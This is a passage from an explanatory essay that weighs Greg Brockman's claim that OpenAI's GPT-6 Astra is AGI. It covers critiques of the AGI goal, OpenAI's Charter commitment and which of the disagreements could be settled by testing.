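The objection about learning is harder to judge. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, and that agents had become useful largely because they could write things down. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in a file of notes, as long as it adapts to its user. He said that notes had worked far better than anyone would have expected two years earlier. By his standard, Astra might already satisfy the condition that Altman set for AGI when he launched GPT-5. But Astra did much worse at unfamiliar games when it had to depend on its own notes, so where a system stores its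 memories can matter a good deal in practice.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also rejects the claim, but because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to support a verdict. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. Her objection applies equally to confident claims that AGI has not arrived.

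### Should anyone be asking?

Some researchers think the question does harm. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors describe six traps the goal creates. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", their term for postponing hard decisions about what a system is for because a general system will supposedly handle anything. They also argue that a vague goal encourages bad science, since no experiment can show that a laboratory has failed to reach it. They want researchers to state specific goals and let more people help choose them.

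Their criticism fits Brockman's statement well, because he did not specify any result that would have made him say "not yet". It fits Google DeepMind less well, whose researchers have at least proposed a way to test for the abilities they require.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they do not expect AI to cross a threshold comparable to the first nuclear explosion, which anyone could see had happened and which had immediate consequences. Businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, they argue, so even a very capable system would change the economy gradually. They conclude that a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives governments and employers nothing to act on.

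The Astra launch supports this. OpenAI also announced that the model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the release, added safeguards and kept the most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary customers, as Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and Forlini report. OpenAI had decided in advance to take precautions if a model reached that threshold, which concerned one dangerous ability. Brockman's remark about AGI did not change anyone's access.

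Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is less reassuring when an AI company uses its own systems, because it can put a better research agent to work the same day. If such agents greatly accelerated AI research, the effects could be sudden, even if other organisations had not yet changed how they work. But the ability to monitor would then be automated research, which companies can measure without deciding whether to call it AGI.

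One promise still depends on the term AGI. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and Hassabis's October forecast is close to that. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman believes, no other project can build it first and the promise no longer serves a purpose. Otherwise, OpenAI should be able to say how close Google would have to come for the promise to apply.

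### Which disagreements are about facts?

Restating a disputed claim without the term AGI usually shows whether people disagree about what a system can do or about what the term means. Walsh doubts that Astra has every human mental ability, but Brockman did not say that it does. He thinks Astra can usefully operate almost any software, which Walsh did not deny. The two might agree about everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

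Other disagreements would remain after the restatement, such as whether Astra does most computer-based jobs better than the people who now hold them. Evaluators could find out by testing it on a representative sample of whole jobs. They could also test whether an agent with a file of notes improves at a job over months. If it did, Brockman's view that the location of memory is a detail would look much stronger.

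Defining AGI involves value judgements that no experiment can settle, such as whether physical work should count and whether AGI must match most people or the most creative people. Johnson asks why economic value should define general intelligence, when it leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement unless somebody pays for them. Companies with a commercial interest in AGI are not the only ones entitled to make these judgements.

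OpenAI could still make its definition testable by settling the points the Charter leaves open and letting outsiders run the comparison. The expert panel of October 2025 might have had to settle similar points before it could verify anything.
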